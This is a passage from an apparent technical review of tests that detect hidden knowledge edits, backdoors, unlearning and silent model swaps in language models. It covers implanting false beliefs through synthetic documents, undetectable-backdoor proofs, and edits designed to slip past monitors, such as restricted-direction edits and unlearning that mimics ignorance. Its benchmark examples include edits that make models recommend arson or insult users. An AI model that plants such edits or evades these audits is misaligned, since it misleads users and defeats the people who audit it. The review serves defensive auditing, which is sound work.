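Testing the flagged facts again with new prompts has limited benefit because the model's answers about facts it has learned poorly are likely to shift again. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, about 6 edited facts and 25 unedited ones would be flagged both times, and precision would rise to 20%. If half of the 500 false alarms instead came back because the model had learned those facts poorly, about 262 would remain after the second round, and precision would be only 2.4%.

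The rates in this example are made up, because nobody has measured them for the length test. A cruder test that flags any fact with conflicting answers could do much worse. At GPT-4.1's conflict rates on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, it would flag roughly 2,100 to 3,000 of the 9,990 unedited facts. Those benchmarks are harder than a list of famous landmarks, so the test should flag fewer well-known facts.

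### Edits that hold up under scrutiny

Removing every false alarm would not help detect edits that survive rewording. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that such edits exist. In that study, 24 false claims were inserted, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is much larger than the models in most editing studies. The claims fell into four groups.

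| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | In January 2025, Indonesia withdrew its application to BRICS, a group of emerging economies |
| Earlier event, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | The force of gravity falls with the cube of distance |

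For each claim, the researchers prepared several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, with supporting background and consequences. They compared three ways of inserting the claim into the model. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence facts and edited those into the model. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

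The researchers wanted to know whether a model would use a claim or merely repeat it. One of their false claims was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They had the model write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response better fit the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

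With both prompting and document training, models used the claims in tasks like these, although the egregious claims carried over less well to practical tasks such as writing code. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often inserting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Document training sometimes affected distantly related topics, as when a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

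The researchers tested whether models would keep the implanted claims under pressure. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked the model to find what was wrong with a passage that assumed the claim. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often abandoned the claims, and AlphaEdit's edits also did badly. Models trained on documents kept most of the claims and sometimes defended them with details from the invented background.

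Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a passage stating it. Anyone who can prompt a model can make the same request. However, when the claims were more plausible, the document-trained models usually failed to find the falsehood.

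More reasoning did not help much either. The researchers inserted six false claims into Qwen3 32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently reduced its agreement with the claims. In one response, the model described 350°F as common advice for cakes, compared it with the inserted figure of 450°F, and chose 450°F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning.

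The researchers did not ask the same question in short and long forms and compare the answers, so they did not test the effect of length. The comparison may also put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it had to insert a detailed story through a series of one-sentence edits. The results for events after the training data are less impressive than they look, because the real events were surprising and the unedited model already tended to favour the false versions. On direct questions about these events, the unedited model declined to answer about half the time, compared with 20% for the document-trained model. A model that confidently describes an event from after its training data might therefore deserve a closer look, though web search or a later update could explain it.

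### Whether the model's activations give the claims away

Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They trained the probes on 200 general-knowledge questions to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to the inserted claims. When a claim was inserted by prompting or document training, the probes tended to label it true and the original fact false, except for the most blatantly false claims. Passing this test is weak evidence that a model will stick to a claim when challenged, because prompted claims passed it and the model still abandoned them in debate.

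A stricter experiment trained the probes on examples of inserted claims. The researchers inserted 20 false claims and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other facts they had not inserted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false claims. But they missed every claim inserted by training on documents if it was about events after the original training data ends, and three of the five about earlier events.

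The successes may partly reflect the style of the training documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. When the researchers removed the inserted true claims from the probes' training data, the probes caught more of the false claims about earlier events. Without those true claims, a probe can do well by recognising any inserted claim, true or false. That would suit a tester who wants to find edits and doesn't need to know whether the model "believes" them.

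### Which edits the shift score would miss

The length test should find shallow edits more easily than deep ones. A document-trained model that gave the same false answer to every prompt would have a shift score of 0.

Unedited models also make stable errors. Wu and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by how accurately and consistently 16 unedited models answered them. Some questions, including a sizeable cluster in high school statistics, produced wrong answers that hardly changed when a neutral sentence was placed before the question. The researchers suggest that these errors reflect misconceptions the models share. A tester could put a suspect question to several unrelated models. If they all give the same false answer, a common misconception is more likely than an edit. If only one does, the tester has some reason to suspect an edit, but the answer could still be an ordinary error.

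*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a belief changes with context probably depends mostly on its content and much less on where it came from. This can't be true of every edit, because the same facts held up much better under MEMIT than under MEND. But it fits the finding that the fragile document-trained claims were the implausible ones. A high shift score for a document-trained claim might then show only that the claim was implausible.

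The length test might therefore be most useful for edits that readers are likely to notice without it, such as the wrong city for the Eiffel Tower or the wrong law of gravity. Readers are much less likely to notice a false report about a golfer's contract. Locate-and-edit methods designed to be robust to rewording or added context, such as CoRE, can also produce a weaker signal. The test could still catch quick edits, and many people who tamper with a model may not bother to produce tens of thousands of documents.

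### Changes that no efficient black-box test can find

Some hidden changes cannot be detected with any practical set of prompts. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. A backdoor in a classifier lets someone with a secret key make a small change to an input and get the output they want.

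Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a version with a backdoor. A black-box tester T can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see how the model works. After its queries, T either raises an alarm or does not. The backdoor is undetectable in this sense if, for every efficient T,

|Pr[T raises an alarm on h̃] − Pr[T raises an alarm on h]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the secret key is to break. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that number. However often the tester raises alarms on edited models, it will therefore raise them almost equally often on clean ones.

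The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. It shows that without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ is computationally infeasible, even for a tester who can query both.

Ordinary knowledge edits can still be detected despite this theorem. An edit meant to mislead the public has to show up in answers to ordinary questions, and a tester can ask those questions too. The theorem matters for false answers that appear only after a secret trigger. It is formally stated for classifiers, not for language models that write free text, but it still gives a strong reason not to treat a clean result, on any number of prompts, as proof that a model contains no hidden changes.

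Access to the weights does not always make a backdoor detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under other cryptographic assumptions, that an efficient tester can fail to detect a backdoor even with the complete model and its training data. Their proof covers two training methods much simpler than those used for language models.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on how well an attacker can hide a model's backdoor trigger by poisoning its training data. If information about the trigger enters the model only through the labels on its training examples, an attacker who can teach the model to recognise the trigger has shown that the trigger is learnable. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can then learn to recognise it too. The result is about reconstructing the trigger, which is a different task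 from detecting that a model has one. It does not cover attackers who write a change directly into the weights, and a tester with text-only access would have neither the weights nor, in most cases, any examples of the trigger.

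## Trained detectors that read answers and token probabilities

A tester has to write the rule for a shift score by hand. A tester can instead collect answers from an edited model, label the ones that concern edited facts, and train a classifier to recognise them. Li and colleagues did this with KETIBench, a set of 1,432 questions. Some of their detectors used only information that a commercial interface might return.

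### The KETIBench experiment

The benchmark covers five kinds of edit, four of them harmful. For each kind it also includes unedited questions on similar subjects.

| Kind of edit | Example | Edited | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural misleading | Asked how to handle noisy neighbours, the model recommends arson | 307 | 79 |
| Misinformation | Asked whether cheating on taxes is acceptable, it approves | 307 | 76 |
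| Factual update | Asked what position Cadwalader Evans held, it names a seat in Pennsylvania's legislature | 221 | 38 |
| Bias | Asked whether straight people may wear pink, it says they may not | 178 | 45 |
| Offensiveness | Asked what a rectangle is, it insults the user | 144 | 37 |

Many of the harmful answers came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful text, and GPT-4o wrote a question to fit each one. The unedited questions on harmful subjects came from a different collection.

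Li and colleagues used FT-M, GRACE and UnKE to edit four open models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 2 13B chat, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and GPT-2 XL. GRACE adds a lookup table between layers, which replaces a vector when the input is close enough to a stored one. UnKE retrains part of a layer to insert free-form text. The researchers wanted methods that don't depend on a named subject, so they didn't test ROME or MEMIT.

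To imitate a closed model, they gave three of their detectors only the question, the answer and, in two cases, log probabilities. All three detectors use BERT, a small language model from Google that turns text into vectors:

- **Text only:** BERT encodes the question and the answer, and a linear layer converts the two vectors into a score for each class.
- **Text and summary statistics:** the linear layer also receives the maximum, mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities.
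- **Text and LSTM:** an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order, processes the log probabilities token by token and passes its result to the linear layer.

The detectors sorted each question into one of six classes: the five kinds of edit and "unedited". They were trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest. The table gives their F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with a classifier that reads hidden states for comparison.

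| Detector | FT-M | GRACE | UnKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.771 | 0.763 | 0.796 |
| Text and summary statistics | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.782 |
| Text and LSTM | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.818 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

Log probabilities improved detection a lot for FT-M, a little for UnKE and not at all for GRACE. Across the four models and three methods, the text-only detector averaged 0.78, the LSTM version 0.80 and logistic regression 0.82. The paper's overall average, 0.745 over 92 trials, is lower because it includes some weaker hidden-state classifiers.

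On these figures, a tester who can only read text loses surprisingly little. But the detectors had the most trouble with unedited facts, where errors are false alarms. The test set should contain nearly 350 edited questions and just over 80 unedited ones. On average, the text-only detector missed 34 of the edits (10%) and flagged 24 of the unedited questions (29%). The LSTM version missed only 13 edits (4%) but flagged 31 unedited questions (37%). An alarm from either would multiply the odds of an edit by only about 3, slightly less for the LSTM version despite its higher F1.

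### Questions that give the class away

These detectors read the question as well as the answer, and the classes differ in subject matter. A question about taking revenge on neighbours probably belongs to the behavioural class whatever the model replies. Differences in style between the collections could also help a detector pick out the unedited questions. A detector that read only the questions would show how much these differences help. Li and colleagues do not report one, but several of their other results suggest that the effect is large.

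UnKE failed almost completely on two of the models. Llama 2 13B gave the inserted answer 1.2% of the time before editing and 2.1% after, while GPT-2 XL gave it 1.4% of the time both before and after. The text-only detector still scored 0.778 on Llama 2 13B and 0.721 on GPT-2 XL. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces that can reveal an editor's intentions. This is possible, since a failed edit may change an answer without producing the intended one, but a detector that recognised the subject of the question would get similar scores.

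GRACE allows a cleaner check. On rephrased questions, its edits produced the inserted answer only 3% to 4% of the time, presumably because the lookup table rarely found a match. Without a match, the model should answer as it did before the edit, so its text can't contain any trace of the edit. Yet the text-only detector averaged 0.76 on rephrased questions, almost the same as its 0.78 on the originals.

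The researchers also ran detectors on unedited models, where "unedited" is always the right label. The reported F1 scores are very low, but they average over classes that cannot occur in this test. Dividing the reported recall by the reported precision corrects for this and gives the share of answers that the detector labelled correctly, which the table shows for the LSTM version.

| Detector trained on edits by | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-2 XL |
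|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 99% | 49% | 14% | 74% |
| GRACE | 13% | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| UnKE | 25% | 18% | 23% | 11% |

In nine of the twelve cases, the detector labeled between 11% and 25% of the unedited model's answers "unedited" and raised false alarms on the rest. About 19% of KETIBench's questions are unedited. If the researchers put the same test questions to the unedited models, as seems likely, a detector that relied only on the question would label about 19% of the answers "unedited" whichever model wrote them, which is within that range.

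The 99% for FT-M on Llama 3.1 8B is a real exception. FT-M tends to make a model nearly certain of the inserted words. In one example, the first six tokens of an inserted answer all had probabilities of at least 0.986. The detector had probably learned to use this certainty as a sign of editing, which would explain why it classified the unedited model correctly. It would also explain why the same detector scored only 0.075 on GRACE's edits, about the score it would get by labeling everything unedited. In one GRACE example, the token probabilities ranged from 0.06 to 0.94. Log probabilities therefore revealed edits here, but the signal was specific to FT-M and worked much less well on two of the other models.

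Other detectors transferred well between editing methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM version trained on GRACE edits scored 0.764 on FT-M edits, no worse than on GRACE edits. Li and colleagues see this as a promising sign for detecting edits by unknown methods. We would also expect good transfer from a detector that relies on the questions, since those are the same for every editing method.

A fairer test would put every question to both an edited and an unedited copy of the model, so that each question appeared in both classes. Even then, the detector would be hard to train for a closed model. Li and colleagues trained theirs on labelled edits from the model they were testing. An outsider has no such labels and would have to train the detector on an open model and hope it also worked on the closed one.

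### Edits made through the prompt

A detector can also look for false claims that somebody has added to the prompt without changing the model. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) imagined a service that secretly adds an IKE editing prompt to a user's question and returns the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. They trained a logistic regression classifier on those ten probabilities, without the tokens themselves, using 2,000 questions from CounterFact with and without an editing prompt.

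| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 88.3 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 |

The same questions appear in both classes, so their subject can't explain these scores, but prompt length might. The unedited prompts averaged about 8 tokens and the edited ones 877, most of them demonstrations of how to use a new fact. The classifier may have detected any long context, whether its contents were true or false. Adding true facts and demonstrations in the same format to the unedited questions would show whether it detects edited facts or only long contexts. A classifier that detects only long contexts could wrongly flag the many honest services that add long instructions to every question. Even on this test set, the precision and recall for Llama 3.1 8B imply false alarms on about 21% of unedited questions.

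The candidate words may be more useful than the shape of the distribution. In GPT-J, more than 60% of the original first choices were still among the top ten after an IKE edit. A tester who saw Rome ranked first and Paris close behind would have reason to look further, although an unedited model that was uncertain could produce the same list.

Youssef and colleagues also looked for tokens that make a model ignore the text before them. Placing the start-of-text token just before the question restored the original output for 76% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 61% in GPT-J, but did not help with Llama 3.1. A user could compare answers with and without such a token if the service accepted it as input. However, the ordinary tokens the researchers found also changed 25% to 30% of the answers to unedited prompts.

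Mao and colleagues repeated this kind of detection in EditRisk-Bench, though only on GPT-2 XL. They report high accuracy for ROME and MEMIT using outputs and internal representations, and that output probabilities alone were enough to detect IKE. But the detectors had to be trained separately for each editing method, and they generalised poorly to methods they weren't trained on. These results are less encouraging than the transfer results from KETIBench, and probably a better guide for a tester who doesn't know how an attacker made the edit.

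### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

Research on unlearning provides a similar case with better controls. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, without affecting the rest. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from an original model or from a version that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Both versions received the same questions, so the classifiers could not use differences in the questions to tell them apart.

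Chen and colleagues tested two unlearning methods. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, and NPO trains the model away from its original answers about it. They report detecting unlearning with more than 90% accuracy, even on unrelated questions, and found it easier to detect in larger models. But they note in their conference poster that the traces are especially clear in activations, which a tester with text-only access cannot see.

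Papernotes' unofficial summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* gives separate results for text. After RMU, a classifier reading answers to general-knowledge questions was right 54% of the time for Zephyr 7B, 79% for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for Yi 34B. Guessing would score 50%. NPO was much easier to detect, at 99% to 100% on Zephyr 7B, because it degrades a model's answers in general. Training the Llama 3.1 8B classifier only on answers about hazardous subjects lowered its accuracy on general questions after RMU from 79% to 52%.

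These results show that a model's answers can carry traces of a change even when the questions are unrelated to it. A knowledge edit should leave fainter traces than unlearning, because it usually targets one fact, while unlearning removes a whole subject. The classifier also needs training answers from both the original and the altered model, which a tester may not have.

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (*FUMA*, 2025), Mou, Deepak and colleagues studied a problem closer to finding a single edited fact. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn one question and its answer, then gave GPT-4 five questions with the altered model's answers and asked which question the altered model had unlearned.

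GPT-4 picked the right question out of five 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, a difference that could easily be luck. When all five questions were about the same topic, its top three choices included the right one 72% of the time, compared with 60% by chance, so the text may have contained a weak signal. Scores based on the model's token probabilities were right at most 22.7% of the time, while a test that used the model's weights was right 99% of the time. GPT-4 had only one answer to each question and no training examples, so a trained detector given several answers to each question might do better.

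Some unlearning methods are also designed to imitate ordinary ignorance. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes one called LUNAR, which moves the model's internal representation of the unwanted material towards that of questions the model cannot answer, such as questions about invented people. If this worked perfectly, a tester could not tell from the model's reply whether the knowledge had been removed or the model had never had it.

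### How many samples can replace a log probability

A tester who counts repeated answers in place of log probabilities needs few samples for common answers but a great many for rare ones. If a model gives an answer with probability q, the chance that the answer is missing from n independent samples is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

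For a probability of 1%, this comes to 299 samples. Measuring the probability takes many more. Keeping the standard error, √(q(1 − q)/n), to a tenth of q requires

n = 100(1 − q)/q

which is 9,900 samples when q is 1%.

| Probability of the answer | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Samples for a standard error of a tenth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 100 |
| 10% | 29 | 900 |
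| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |

Suppose Paris has a probability of 1% after a short question about the Eiffel Tower and 2% after a long one. A tester would need to sample about 2,300 answers to each question for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An interface that returned the top 20 log probabilities would probably show the difference in two queries.

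A lower temperature can make an unlikely answer even harder to find by sampling. If Rome and Paris are the only possible answers and Paris has a probability of 1% at a temperature of 1, its probability falls to about 0.01% at a temperature of 0.5. The tester would then need about 29,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing Paris at least once.

Sampling has some advantages over reading log probabilities. A tester who samples answers can count "Paris" and "It's in Paris" as the same answer, but the two have separate log probabilities because each log probability applies to one token at one position. Samples also reflect the different lines of reasoning a model may follow before it answers. The log probabilities of a final answer depend on the particular reasoning before it, so they may make the model look more certain than it is.

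A tester needs few samples to detect very high token probabilities. In the FT-M example above, the probabilities of the six opening tokens multiply to 0.96, so about 19 of 20 samples at a temperature of 1 would begin with the same words. For an unedited answer that Li and colleagues also list, the figure is 0.45, or about 9 of 20. A tester could look for FT-M's unusually high probabilities by counting how often an answer repeats word for word. Unedited models also repeat their answers about well-learned facts, so the tester would also need the control facts used for the shift score. Counting repeats would probably miss edits made with GRACE, because the opening tokens in the GRACE example have a combined probability of less than one in a thousand.

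## Comparing a model with a record of its earlier behaviour

A tester who has a model's answers from before a suspected edit can compare them directly with its current answers. This helps most when the edited answer stays the same however the question is worded. If a model trained on synthetic documents always puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its shift score is 0, but a stored answer of "Paris" would show that its answer has changed.

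A reference model that the tester can still run is more useful than a file of stored outputs, because the file covers only the questions somebody asked before the edit. For an open model, the developer's original download can serve as the reference. For a closed model, the tester will usually have only a file, because providers retire old versions.

Because answers vary from one sample to the next, the tester needs to know whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

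### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard two-sample problem. Let P be the reference's distribution of replies to a set of prompts, and Q the distribution from the model under test. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. They measure the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two replies are. Theirs is based on the Hamming distance and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

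k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

Padding brings short replies up to full length. For a single prompt,

MMD = E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(z₁, z₂)] − 2E[k(y₁, z₁)]

where y₁ and y₂ are independent replies from P, and z₁ and z₂ are independent replies from Q. If the models behave identically, a reply from one resembles a reply from the other as closely as two replies from the same model resemble each other, and the terms cancel. With several prompts, the test compares only replies to the same prompt and averages the results. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

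For one-word answers, the formula reduces to the sum of (p − q)² over the possible answers, where p and q are an answer's probabilities under the two models. If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 5% to 99% and "Paris" is the only other answer, the MMD for that prompt is 2 × 0.94² = 1.77, close to the maximum of 2.

The researchers tested the method by having models continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for up to 50 tokens. They compared Llama and Mistral models with copies that they had quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight to save computing) or watermarked (biased towards certain words so that software can recognise the text later). With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%.

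Commercial interfaces often return plain text without marking token boundaries. Comparing replies character by character made the test weaker. The table gives the test's power with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference.

| Model under test | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, watermarked | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 8 bits | 7% |

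The researchers set the test to raise false alarms 5% of the time, so 7% is barely better than chance.

In summer 2024, the test was run on 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta released, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies seemed less varied than the original's, but the test could not show what Perplexity had changed.

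In the experiment closest to knowledge editing, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 coding examples. They could usually detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles, even after a single pass through the data. They suggest that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one subject, and that this may matter for model editing. An edit made by training on synthetic documents might therefore show up on unrelated prompts, while ROME's much narrower edits are less likely to do so.

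### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Sending each prompt to a provider ten times is expensive and conspicuous. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once and compare the reply with 100 replies from their own copy of the model. The test has three steps:

1. For each token of a reply, find its place in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, and take the logarithm. The reply's score is the average of these, so a reply made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
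2. Compute r, the share of the 100 reference replies that score lower than the provider's reply, breaking ties at random.
3. Repeat for n prompts. If the provider is serving the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures departures from this:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

Here r_(i) is the i-th smallest of the n values.

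Zhu and colleagues considered a provider that sends only some of its traffic to a substitute model. They averaged each test's power over every share of traffic, from none to all. With 100 queries per test, their test scored 0.39 for a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the MMD test scored 0.21. Their test was also better at detecting hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers, scoring 0.86 to 0.90 against 0.75 to 0.82. Neither test could detect an 8-bit version of Gemma. Both scored about 0.05, the same as a test that raises an alarm at random 5% of the time.

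The new test is also less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One provider's version of Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test flagged this version every time. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time, close to the 19% for the new test.

These gains don't help much with a single edited fact. If the reference nearly always answers Paris and the provider's model answers Rome, r for that prompt will be close to 1, but a few values near 1 are normal among 100 prompts even without an edit. A rough calculation from the formula suggests that about 10 of the 100 prompts must concern the edited fact for the test to have an even chance of raising an alarm. The test also needs a copy of the model that the tester can run, which rules out closed models.

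### Allowing for honest differences between providers

Honest providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that added system prompts can distort text enough for these tests to flag honest providers as having swapped models. A tester can avoid this by raising the detection threshold, but the test then misses more real changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) evaluates versions of the MMD and rank tests calibrated against 16 to 19 legitimate configurations per setting. With 200 requests, neither ever detected a provider that answered 10% of them with a different model.

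*API-TAIL* proposes scoring each reply separately. Let s_t be the surprisal of token t, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, and let H_t and σ_t² be the mean and variance of the surprisal that the reference model would produce at that position. The score is

z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

The test first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which corrects for most harmless differences in configuration. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than any legitimate configuration would normally produce. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never detected it in one of the other three.

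Scoring each reply separately is better for detecting an edited fact than averaging over all replies. If only two one-word answers are possible and the reference gives one of them probability p, that answer scores √((1 − p)/p). If the reference gives Rome a probability of 5%, Rome scores 4.4, so the reply would stand out and the tester could see which question produced it. One such reply would not establish an edit, because the unaltered model would also answer Rome about once in 20 tries. In a long reply, ordinary variation in the other words could hide the wrong city.

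### Monitors that read one token at a time

Some tests are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* requests a single token in reply to the prompt "x", along with the log probabilities of the top candidates. These fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so the method averages them over several requests:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of tokens that appear among the candidates, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i before and after. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

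The method had an average AUROC of 0.915 on a benchmark of small model changes that the researchers built. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. In more than four months of monitoring 189 commercial endpoints, it found 37 probable changes. The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

The benchmark contains fine-tuned, pruned and randomly perturbed models, but no knowledge edits. All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the update to a few directions. In one small model, the update after a single LoRA step was about 3,000 times smaller than after a step of full fine-tuning. A ROME edit can be large, but its formula is meant to keep the effect on a prompt like "x" small. In the earlier worked example, the full edit moved the gap between Rome and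 Paris by 8 logits. If "x" received 1% of that, the gap would move by only 0.08 logits. For live endpoints, the researchers ignored average shifts below 1.0.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, extend this kind of monitoring to interfaces that return only text. Their method, B3IT, uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied. If one of two tied tokens gains a lead of δ logits, its probability at temperature T becomes

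1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

With δ = 0.01, this probability is 50.2% at a temperature of 1, almost indistinguishable from a tie, but 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At very low temperatures, a tiny change to the model can therefore turn an even mixture of two tokens into the same token almost every time.

To find border inputs, a tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different first tokens. Limited numerical precision and variation in the provider's hardware make exact ties fairly common, although in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They stored 50 replies to each of five border inputs and later sent each input three more times. They then compared the old and new replies using total variation distance, the same measure as the shift score.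 The method had an average AUROC of 0.90, and 0.87 for models changed by one step of fine-tuning. It cost $2.20 a year.

They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. In his own summary, *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls the redirection silent despite the announcement, because software using the old name would have kept working.

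The theory behind B3IT gives a reason to doubt that it would find a careful knowledge edit. Sensitivity depends on

hᵀJᵀΣJh / T²

where h is the direction of the change in the weights, J describes how the logits respond to the weights, and Σ is the covariance of the token choice. At a border input, this grows without limit as T approaches 0, unless hᵀJᵀΣJh is zero. Chauvin and colleagues show that it is not zero for almost any direction, so a random change would be detectable. But editing methods do not choose directions at random. They look for changes that leave other outputs alone, and AlphaEdit restricts itself to them. An edit need not achieve this perfectly to escape notice, because real border inputs are not perfect ties and real interfaces add noise. B3IT also needs control over temperature, which rules out GPT-6 models when reasoning is on.

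In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) uses one-word answers to identify which model an endpoint is serving. He sent 165 models ten simple requests in four languages, such as to name a random number or a favourite colour. Models' answers to such requests are not very random, and the pattern differs from model to model. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

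Bruckner compared the distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. With all 40 combinations of request and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. With 16 combinations and 240 queries, the rate was 9.5%.

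| Comparison | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the answers from one model | 0.140 |
| The same model from two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

A model with one edited fact would almost certainly look like the same model. For example, editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower should not affect which colour the model names as its favourite, and any small side effect would be detectable only if it exceeded the variation between two halves of one model's answers.

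*You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of text from different times using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It reports detecting changes of model and subtle prompt injections, which are extra instructions slipped into the model's input. It also proposes community-run "observatories" that would collect and share outputs, which could help a tester who had no reason to store answers before an edit.

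### The chance of asking about the edited fact

A test on general prompts must first include one that the edit affects. Suppose that one random prompt in 1,000 touches the edited fact. The chance that a set of m prompts includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^m

For the 25 prompts that Gao and colleagues used, this is 2.5%. The table also shows a rarer fact.

| Prompts in the test | 1 in 1,000 touches the fact | 1 in 100,000 touches the fact |
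|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3.0% |

Even 1 in 1,000 is a high estimate. Few questions to a chatbot are about where the Eiffel Tower is, and an edited fact about a golfer's contract would come up far less often.

The MMD test averages over all prompts, so including a relevant one is not enough to detect an edit. If one prompt in 25 has an MMD of 1.77 and the others have not changed, the average is 0.07. The other 24 prompts add only noise, and they add more of it when they call for 50-token continuations, in which dozens of words can vary, while the edited answer differs by a single word. Collecting more replies to the same 25 prompts reduces the noise but cannot reveal an edit that none of them covers.

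### Keeping a record of candidate facts

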